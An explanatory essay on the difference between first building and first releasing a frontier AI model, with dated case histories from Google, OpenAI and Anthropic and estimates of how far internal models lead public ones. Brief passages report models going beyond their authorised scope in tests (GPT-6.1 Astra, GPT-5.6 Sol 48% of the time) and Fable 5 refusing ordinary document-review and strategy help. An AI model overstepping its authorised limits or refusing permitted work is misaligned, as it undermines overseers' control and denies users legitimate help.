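# First to Build or First to Release: Two Meanings of Leading the AI Race

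## What does it mean to be first?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which commentators usually call the AI race. A company can be the first to have a model with a certain ability or the first to let the public use one, and these may be different companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI provided an example in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's staff began using a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, a limited set of partners would use it for cyber defence. On 23 April OpenAI announced a rival model in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and began opening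 it to paying customers the same day. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that each had substantially exceeded the earlier trend in hacking ability.

Anthropic had a model of this class and kept it from the public, while OpenAI released one. This does not show that Anthropic built first. Nearly 200 early-access partners had tried GPT-5.5 before 23 April, so OpenAI must have had the model for some time by then. The dates 24 February and 23 April are not comparable, because the first is Anthropic's internal date and the second is OpenAI's public one.

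Naming the dates separately prevents that mistake. The *capability date* is the day a developer first has a model that can do a given thing, whether or not outsiders know. The *release date* is the day the developer makes a model with that capability available to the general public. The *release lag* is the time between these two dates. One developer's *capability lead* over another is how much earlier its capability date is, and its *release lead* is how much earlier its release date is.

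### The steps from training to release

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. When training finishes, the model's abilities are in the weights, even if nobody has looked for them yet. In practice, it is hard to say exactly when training finishes. Developers save copies along the way, which Anthropic calls snapshots and AISI calls checkpoints. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally before it had the final snapshot.

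A developer learns what its model can do by testing it. The first signs of Mythos Preview's unusual strength appeared during training. Anthropic became worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

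*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model for its own work, such as coding and AI research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development, when a system is not yet operational. An internally deployed system already performs tasks and produces value. For instance, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to improve the software that serves GPT-5.5 to customers, and an internal version of the model helped to find a new proof in combinatorics. Stix and colleagues think a growing number of systems will probably be used only internally, possibly for as long as they are in service.

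All of this lies on the capability side. The developer has the model, and the public cannot use it.

A model's release date is the day it becomes generally available. GPT-5.5 reached subscribers to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on 23 April. It reached the API, the interface through which other companies build products on a model, a day later. Most of these users had to pay, but access still counts as general because anyone could do so. Some developers also publish a model's weights for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Publishing the weights counts as release too, and if a developer offers both kinds of access, the earlier date is the release date. The *public frontier* is the highest level of capability that any generally available model has reached. Acharya and Delaney use it in *Managing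 Risks from Internal AI Systems* as the baseline that a company's internal systems may be well ahead of.

Announcing a model is separate from both building and releasing it, because an announcement changes what outsiders know but not what they can do. Before the announcement, a developer may hold an *undisclosed model*, one whose existence or abilities only people inside the company know about. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An announcement therefore shows only that the capability date was no later than that day, if the claim is true. Release may come months after the public learns of a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the public already knew of another OpenAI model that had performed at gold-medal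 level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney observed at the time, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, that this model was still months from release.

*Restricted access* means access for chosen outside partners or testers, but not for the general public. It is the harder of the two to classify, since people outside the company use the model. Anthropic itself uses the word "release" inconsistently. In its document on Mythos Preview, it explains a decision "not to release" the model for general availability and, a few pages later, a decision to "release" it to a small number of partners. The usual division between internal and external deployment does not settle whether a model has been released either. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that Stix and colleagues quote, counts access for private customers as well as the public as external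 deployment. By that definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview externally on 7 April. But companies that had not been chosen could not get the model on any terms, so it had no release date. With GPT-5.5, by contrast, partners had access first and gave OpenAI feedback, and general availability followed.

### A date for each ability

A company can also release a model without some of its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes two products with the same weights. Fable 5 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 is limited to vetted partners that defend critical software. The difference between them is a set of classifiers, automatic filters that detect requests in risky fields, mainly cybersecurity and biology. When a cyber filter triggers on Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable 5 performs about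 as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and about as well as Mythos 5 where no filter triggers. The 9 June release therefore gave the public the model's skill at ordinary programming but not its skill at writing exploits. OpenAI took a similar but less strict approach with GPT-5.5. The public version had stricter cyber classifiers than its predecessors, and users whom OpenAI had verified could work with fewer restrictions.

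The definition of a release date refers to "a model with that capability" rather than a named model because a capability can reach the public in a successor even if the model that first had it never comes out. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of the same class at scale. For most purposes, Fable 5 was such a successor. Counting from 24 February, Anthropic's release lag for those purposes was fifteen weeks, and for hacking it was still growing.

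### What it takes to have a capability

It is harder to date when a model gained a capability than when it was released, partly because of secrecy. A model may also be able to do something before anyone discovers that it can, or before anyone can rely on it, and it is not obvious which of these moments should count as the date.

AISI's tests show how much the choice matters. For one set of hacking tasks, the institute capped each model at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, a limit it says understates what the models can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, which would each take a human expert eight hours or more. When AISI lifted the cap, the same model, with unchanged weights, also solved the sixth on every attempt. A developer that tests on a small budget could easily have a model with an ability for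 months without knowing it, and on the strict definition its capability date would already have passed.

Then there is reliability. AISI's headline measure asks how long a task a model can complete with 80% success, the length being the time a human expert would need; for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the answer was 16 minutes. The institute also runs larger simulations, among them "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the capability in question is completing the attack at all, both companies had it. If it is completing the attack more often than not, only Anthropic did, and at 80% neither did. (Ten attempts each are also too few to be confident that the gap is real.)

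The score of 6 out of 10 came from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested before. The newer checkpoint did better than its predecessor and completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no earlier model had completed. Both checkpoints went by the same name. 24 February is therefore a fair date for Anthropic's first use of the model, but not for everything the model could later do. Kwon and Casper expect such drift to be common inside companies because customers want stable versions but employees do not need them, so an internal system can change continuously without milestones to date it by.

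A usable capability date therefore needs a stated task, success rate and budget. Even then, people can record only the date of the first successful demonstration, and the capability may have existed earlier.

An overall score avoids the need to choose a single task. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, which can be used to compare when developers first reached a given level. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, separate from Epoch's public leaderboard. A single score averages away differences between tasks, and these can be large even within coding. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 82.7% to 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, but lost by 58.6% to 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the repair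 of real software.

### When the order reverses

Once the capability is fixed, the relation between the two kinds of first is a matter of arithmetic. For any one developer,

release date = capability date + release lag.

Suppose that developer A has the capability before developer B. Subtracting A's equation from B's gives

A's release lead = A's capability lead − A's extra lag,

where the extra lag is A's release lag minus B's. If the right-hand side is negative, B releases first. The order of the two developers therefore reverses exactly when the earlier builder's extra lag exceeds its capability lead.

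Suppose A has the capability at month 0 and releases it at month 5, while B has it at month 2 and releases it at month 3.

| Developer | Capability date | Release lag | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 5 months | month 5 |
| B | month 2 | 1 month | month 3 |

A leads by two months on capability, but it waits five months to release while B waits one. A's extra lag is 5 − 1 = 4 months, so its release lead is 2 − 4 = −2 months, meaning B releases two months earlier. If A had waited three months, the two would have released together, and with any shorter wait A would have been first in both senses. A long lag does not change the order if the rival is equally slow. If B had also waited five months, it would have released at month 7, and A would still have led by two months. A developer that never releases has an unlimited lag, so any rival that does release will be first to the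 public, however late it built.

An outsider in this example sees only the releases in months 3 and 5. Without knowing the lags, the outsider can tell only that B had the capability by month 3 and A by month 5, so either could have built it first. The natural conclusion, that B is two months ahead, would be right if the two lags were equal. The public frontier reaches the new level at month 3, three months after the capability first existed, and that gap matches neither A's lag nor B's.

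The sum takes the capability dates as given, but they can depend on what rivals do. A *fast follower* is a developer that catches up by learning from or using what a leader has released. One method is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The filters on Fable 5 also look for attempts at this. But a developer that needs A's release to catch up gets the capability only after that release, so it cannot release first. If B does release before A, it either built the capability independently or learned from A in another way, such as through restricted access or a leak.

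### Inventors, product pioneers and market pioneers

Business researchers drew the same distinction long before language models existed. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, a historical study of about 500 brands, call a firm an *inventor* if it develops patents or important technologies in a new product category. The *product pioneer* is the first firm to develop a working model or sample, and the *market pioneer* is the first to sell. Their example is the mainframe computer. Many firms could claim to be inventors, because much of the early research took place during the Second World War. By wide agreement, the product pioneer was the ENIAC, developed by a team at the University of Pennsylvania. Remington-Rand became the market pioneer in 1951, when it sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau. IBM did not make its first sale until 1953, but it dominated the market by 1955.

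The product pioneer corresponds closely to the developer with the earliest capability date. The market pioneer corresponds less closely to the developer with the earliest release date, because Remington-Rand counted as a market pioneer after one sale to one government office, and a similar contract in AI might provide only restricted access. None of the dates corresponds to the inventor, since a laboratory can publish a method that everyone later relies on without being first to train a model that shows what the method can do.

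Golder and Tellis, who found that almost half of market pioneers failed, defined "pioneer" strictly because most earlier studies had drawn on a business database that let firms describe themselves. The database defined a pioneer as "one of the pioneers in first developing" a product, which does not separate developing a product from selling it and allows several firms to count as first. By that definition, 52% of the firms in the database were pioneers, including direct competitors in the same product category.

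## When have the builder and the releaser been different?

For most of the models below, the only evidence of when the developer first had the model comes from the developer. It usually shows that the model existed by a certain date, but not how much earlier it was built.

### Chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and showed another, LaMDA, at its developer conference in May 2021. Outsiders could not try LaMDA until August 2022, and then only in a small app that restricted what they could talk about. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022, eighteen months after Google showed LaMDA. The next month, Google executives told employees that the company had been cautious because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more than a start-up's. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, let people in the US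 and UK join a waiting list on 21 March, and dropped the waiting list in May.

Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's ChatGPT are probably the clearest case on record of one company building first and another releasing first. OpenAI has said that the model underneath ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, when Google had already had a fluent chatbot for at least half a year. But Google took nearly two years to release its chatbot, which was longer than its lead, so OpenAI released first. The size of Google's lead depends on how good a conversation has to be to count, since OpenAI's GPT-3 could already hold one of sorts in 2020. It is also hard to measure because nobody ran the same tests on LaMDA and ChatGPT at the time.

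Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In March 2023, the company said it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and had begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Businesses could apply for access from 14 March 2023. Anthropic opened a website to the public in the US and UK that July, with Claude 2.

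OpenAI won the race to release with ChatGPT in November 2022, but it too had a stronger model that it had not released. GPT-4 had finished training in August, but ChatGPT ran on an older model. OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic announced Claude, and said it had spent six months making the model safer. Some people had already used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft's new Bing, which opened to a waiting list in February, ran on an early version. In the autumn of 2022, then, at least three companies had chatbots that they were not offering to the public.

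### Models shown before they were sold

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented results from o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and invited safety researchers to apply for early access. It released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Between those dates, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

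OpenAI's explanation for the wait changed over time. In December the company cited safety testing. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. In April he reversed this plan. He said that combining everything in GPT-5 was harder than the company had expected, and that OpenAI also wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

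The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 differed from the one it had previewed in December. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a visual puzzle test, had measured 75.7% for the preview at the lower of two computing budgets. The released model, which OpenAI had tuned for use in products, scored 53% at its medium setting. So the April date is when a product called o3 was released, but not the ability that had impressed people in December.

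On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's mathematics olympiad problems. Altman said OpenAI would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Olympiad officials had graded Google's answers, whereas OpenAI had recruited former medallists to grade its own. Both companies had tried the same new problems within days of each other, so the two-day gap between the announcements does not show which of them could have solved such problems first.

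Google was quicker to sell a version of its model. On 1 August it gave its highest-paying subscribers a faster variant that performed at bronze level in Google's own tests, and it gave the full version to a small group of mathematicians. In November 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of a mathematics model that it said had achieved gold-level results on the same problems. If that claim is right, anyone with enough hardware could then run a model with gold-level ability, regardless of what OpenAI had done with its experimental model.

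### Claude Mythos Preview and Model 2

Claude Mythos Preview is the best documented of the 2026 cases, because Anthropic published the date its staff began using it, 24 February. Anthropic did not announce the model for another six weeks, although outsiders learned of it from a leak in March. For the next nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, chosen partners could use Mythos Preview, but only for cyber defence. During that time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking ability. It came out almost seven weeks before Fable 5, which lacked that ability.

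Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a narrow stated reason, the model's skill at hacking. The company judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low and wrote that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it made the model generally available. It added in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the choice was voluntary. The cyber filters on Fable 5 fit the reason Anthropic gave. In the month Fable 5 was released, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its new Mythos and Fable models, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

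By August Anthropic had a model stronger than Mythos 5. In a risk report it described "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools). Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quoted the company's explanation that it routinely trains and tests "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". The explanation is plausible, because Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6, and a company might well skip a modest improvement and wait for the next model. But "exploratory" suggests a model kept for experiments, and Anthropic's staff were relying on Model 2 for their daily work.

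### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI was holding back a model of its own at the time. GPT-6 Astra appeared likely to reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September. Business customers and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plans began to get it a day later, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. The release date is therefore 4 September, except for Astra's most powerful hacking abilities, which OpenAI kept for a small group of trusted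 testers.

OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Five days later, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it disclosed that it had been training an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" since 28 August. It had put that model to work on some of the hardest open problems in mathematics on 1 September, two days before Astra's launch. Astra's customers could not have known about the stronger model until the disclosure.

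A further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, never went on sale. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Yet OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as doing this well. In a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while OpenAI reported 0% for GPT-6 Astra. If both accounts are right, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect, although the two sets of tests may have differed.

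OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers and developers on 17 November. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, which is consistent with 6.1 having been dropped from the line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) presents it as a new frontier model for customers' hardest projects. It is not publicly known whether the released model matches the internal model from September.

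### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited its release to vetted cybersecurity experts so that hackers could not misuse it. It also gave the US government early access. According to The Standard, Google said it would gather feedback from testers before making the model widely available. Astra had been on sale for almost four weeks when Google announced Argon.

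The restriction lasted thirteen days. On 13 October, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that consumers needed a paid AI Pro or Ultra plan. The full lag between building and release was longer than thirteen days, because Google had the model before announcing it. Outsiders had also used Argon before Google announced it, since early testers had found a flaw in hospital software with it by 30 September.

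### Models known by their proofs

A mathematical proof is unusual evidence about an unreleased model, because outsiders can check it without access to the model. The companies published several such proofs from August 2026 onward.

OpenAI's result was the first to address a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI found that it need not, because under a smooth outside force the speed can grow without bound in a finite time. About 10,000 agents, copies of the internal model working together, reached this result on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to finish translating and verifying the proof in Lean, a programming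 language in which a computer can check each logical step. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

The timing of this capability is known more precisely than for almost any other model. OpenAI had it by 5 September, and the training run that led to it had begun only eight days earlier. Even so, the company can't name one version of the model that had it, because it switched its agents to a further-trained version partway through. Staff also helped by moving agents from other problems to this one and passing useful ideas between groups. OpenAI therefore demonstrated what a model, a large computing budget and a team of researchers could do together.

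OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They later traced the rumour to unpublished work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at its rival Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The pair had actually solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved it first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the Navier–Stokes result as "not without controversy". As part of the dispute, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. OpenAI denied doing so.

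The proof has held up so far. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years. In October, however, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge University found an embarrassing mismatch between the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code is still an accurate solution and the paper contains something different, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

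On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. This time it withheld the proof as well as the model. On 10 November five external physicists convened by OpenAI said they were satisfied, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They published the Lean code, but the written proof remained private. The result covers only the first half of the problem, which asks whether the theory is mathematically sound.

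Anthropic's best-known results concern the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that, for a certain function, all the zeros that matter for prime numbers lie on a single line. In August, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had raised the proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. This was not a proof of the hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to one.

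On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof after all, and published 17 million lines of Lean code. He had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Sunday 15 November about making it public, so the result existed by then. A computer can check the proof, but somebody must also confirm that the code states the right problem. On 21 November the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* that he had also run the check on his own computer. A later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, said that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the statement. The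 certificate contradicts this and is better evidence, because it comes from the people who did the checking.

Press accounts of the November proof identify the model only as "Claude", without a version. The August result came from an unreleased model, but the proof may not have. If Alpöge used a Claude model that any customer could buy, there was no release lag, and the public lacked only his skill in directing it. It is also unclear whether the model behind his second announcement of 20 November was public. In that announcement, he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, a harder version of OpenAI's result, but they had not yet released numerical data that a key step depends on.

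### The dates side by side

"By" marks a latest possible date, where the developer may have had the model earlier.

| Model | Developer had it | Public learned of it | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | by May 2021 | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard, with a waiting list |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | spring 2022 | by March 2023 | July 2023, as Claude 2; businesses could apply from March |
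| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | by 20 December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, in altered form |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | by 19 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | by 24 February 2026 | leak in March, announcement 7 April 2026 | never; Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, without the hacking ability |
| Claude research version, zeta zeros (Anthropic) | by August 2026 | August 2026 | unknown |
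| Model 2 (Anthropic) | by August 2026 | August 2026 | no release planned |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | by August 2026 | by August 2026 | 4 September 2026, without the strongest hacking abilities |
| Navier–Stokes model (OpenAI) | between 28 August and 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | by 28 September 2026 | by 28 September 2026 | shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 |
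| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | by 30 September 2026 | by 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Yang–Mills model (OpenAI) | by 26 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | unknown |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof (Anthropic) | by 15 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | unknown; possibly public already |

The table has no pair of rival models in 2026 with firm capability dates for both, so it can't establish that one company built first and the other released first. It does show that each of the three companies had models it was not offering to the public.

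### Why the developers waited

Safety testing is the official reason for most of GPT-4's seven-month delay and for part of GPT-6.1 Astra's. Outside experts took part in testing GPT-4, so the testing certainly happened, but it may not have set the release date. A company can prepare a product for sale while the tests are running, and only the company knows which finished last. Unlike GPT-4's tests, Astra's apparently came out badly, though this is based on a press report about tests that OpenAI ran itself.

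Fear of misuse has better outside support as an explanation, at least for Mythos Preview, because the AI Security Institute's tests confirmed the model's hacking ability. But the institute's tests also confirmed GPT-5.5's, and OpenAI released that model, so a real danger did not by itself determine the decision. For Argon, the public has Google's word that misuse was the concern, and little to explain what changed in thirteen days beyond the feedback Google had planned to collect.

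Companies mention cost and scarce computing capacity less often in announcements, perhaps because these reasons make them look less responsible or less rich. Google said in February 2023 that Bard would start with a smaller version of LaMDA, which needed much less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Altman mentioned capacity in connection with GPT-5. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI has not published a price for the model they ran on, but at the $40 per million output tokens it charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, the output alone would cost $5.2 million. Claude used 31 million output tokens to improve the bound on the Riemann zeros, which would cost about $1,240 at the same price. Even if OpenAI had released the Navier–Stokes model, most people could not have afforded to reproduce its most famous result, whereas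 many university departments could have afforded to reproduce Claude's.

Unfinished product work explains much of the delay between o3's preview in December and its release in April. OpenAI is again the main source for this, but here the preview and the product had different test scores, which shows that OpenAI changed the model before selling it. Google similarly had to give up some of its olympiad model's ability to make a faster variant that was usable as a product.

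Google and Anthropic both delayed releasing their chatbots for reasons that depended on what rivals did. Google feared for its reputation and Anthropic did not want to accelerate the field, but both opened their chatbots to outsiders within four months of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's decision is what one would expect from its stated reason, since holding Claude back could no longer keep such a chatbot from the public. Google still risked embarrassing mistakes, and Bard made one in its first advertisement, but staying out of the market had become more damaging.

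The hardest reason to check is that a company never meant to sell the model. Anthropic says this of Model 2, and OpenAI called its olympiad model experimental. Such a statement has no deadline after which it could be proved wrong, and a company can change its plans without having lied about them. A company that kept a model to itself to gain an advantage would also have little reason to describe it differently.

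## How far ahead of the public are the models inside the labs?

Most published estimates put the best internal models between two and six months ahead of the best public ones. These estimates are educated guesses, because measuring the gap properly would require testing models that only their developers have.

### Estimates in months

*Under the Radar*, a paper from the US think tank America First Policy Institute, estimates that in early 2026 the models inside the labs were "about two months" ahead of the public ones. It gives no calculation or source for this number. It attributes the gap to the weeks staff need to turn a newly trained model into a product. They have to make it refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure to run it cheaply, and improve it at important tasks. The paper's example is o3, which took OpenAI four months, twice the estimate.

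*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the value of inside information. Buck imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next few months, and asks how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful to his safety work as a job inside a frontier company. His median guess is 2.5 months, and the company employees he asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers all kinds of information, including training methods and how trustworthy particular managers are, and Buck already hears a good deal of gossip, so the number could be small even if the internal models were far ahead. It is therefore not evidence for the institute's figure of two months, despite being close to it.

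Buck and Anders think the gap between the labs' internal models and the public ones has shrunk. OpenAI kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months before releasing the model in September 2024. Buck and Anders argue that competition now forces companies to release a model soon after testing it, and that the gap will probably keep shrinking unless one company pulls far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

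*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, predicts the opposite. It expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, mainly because governments will be more involved in release decisions. The US government had just intervened in this way. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The withdrawal alone widened the gap between internal and public models for more than two weeks.

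OpenAI's behaviour since then fits the second prediction better. Its Navier–Stokes model existed by 5 September, and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Even if Astra matched the internal model, the lag was over ten weeks. This is only one model, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates the gap at the start of April in terms of ability instead of months. It guesses that the best public models could complete tasks of a bit over an hour with 80% reliability, and the best internal models tasks of a bit under two hours. That difference is somewhat less than one doubling, so the internal models would be ahead by somewhat less than the time it takes task length to double. If task length doubled every four months, for example, the lead would be about three months. The post also suggests that Anthropic's public models may have been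 better for engineering work than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, some of OpenAI's competitors could buy access to better engineering models than OpenAI had built for its own staff.

"Two months ahead" is also ambiguous. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two ways to measure how far one country's models trail another's, and the same distinction applies to the labs and the public. The backward gap is how long ago the labs first had what the public has today. The forward gap is how long the public will have to wait for what the labs have today. Outsiders can work out the backward gap once they know the dates, but the forward gap has to be forecast. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, the forward gap turned out to be fifteen weeks for most purposes, but nobody could have known this at the time.

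Either gap also changes abruptly, because the public's models improve only when someone releases a better one. The day before Anthropic released Fable 5, its best public model was well behind its best internal one. The next day, the two were about equal on ordinary tasks, unless Anthropic already had something better. An estimate such as two months is at best an average over many release cycles.

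### One model, two yardsticks

The size of the gap depends on what one measures and when. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 by one measure and far ahead by another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its own index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 1.5-point gain takes about 39 days. This assumes that a point means the same on both versions of the index, which only Anthropic could check. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, was on sale, so by this measure Anthropic's internal lead over what it sold was little more than a month.

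On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. This is a much bigger difference, but it has no obvious equivalent in months of progress because the score of Anthropic's best model fell between February and June, from 54.8% for Mythos Preview to 50.3% for Mythos 5. This 4.5-point fall may be noise, or Anthropic may have given up some research ability in Mythos 5 to improve it elsewhere. Even if the fall is noise, Model 2's 12.5-point gain over Mythos 5 is probably real.

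Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic may have trained it for internal work without giving it many general skills. This seems plausible. He also infers that for internal purposes Model 2 is several releases ahead, because Anthropic thought it worth comparing with the leap from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That is harder to accept, since Anthropic made the comparison to say that Model 2 was not a leap of that size.

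Anthropic is running out of tests of research ability that might settle the matter. A cybersecurity blogger's guide to the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models already score near the maximum. Two models with near-maximum scores will look roughly equal even if their abilities differ greatly.

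The public can also be further behind than a comparison of models suggests. *Model access for third-parties* lists five reasons outsiders might get less from AI than a lab's employees do. A developer may never release its best model, or may release it late. It may add filters that block legitimate work, charge too much or set usage limits too low, or not let outsiders train the model further for their own tasks. Estimates of the gap in months mainly measure the delay in release. In the comments, a researcher at the think tank Forethought reports that Fable 5 often refused to help review documents and think through strategy, neither of which has much to do with hacking.

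The same post points out that a constant delay matters more if progress speeds up. Its numbers come from the AI Futures group's forecast of how much AI will speed up software research. In that forecast, the best internal models in June 2028 multiply the speed of this research by 2.8, and models three months older multiply it by about 2. In February 2029, the best internal models multiply it by 84, and models three months older by 9. The newest models' advantage grows from 1.4 times to more than nine times, even though the lag stays at three months. These forecasts are speculative, and the post's author thinks they exaggerate the gap for work other than software research.

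### What release dates leave out

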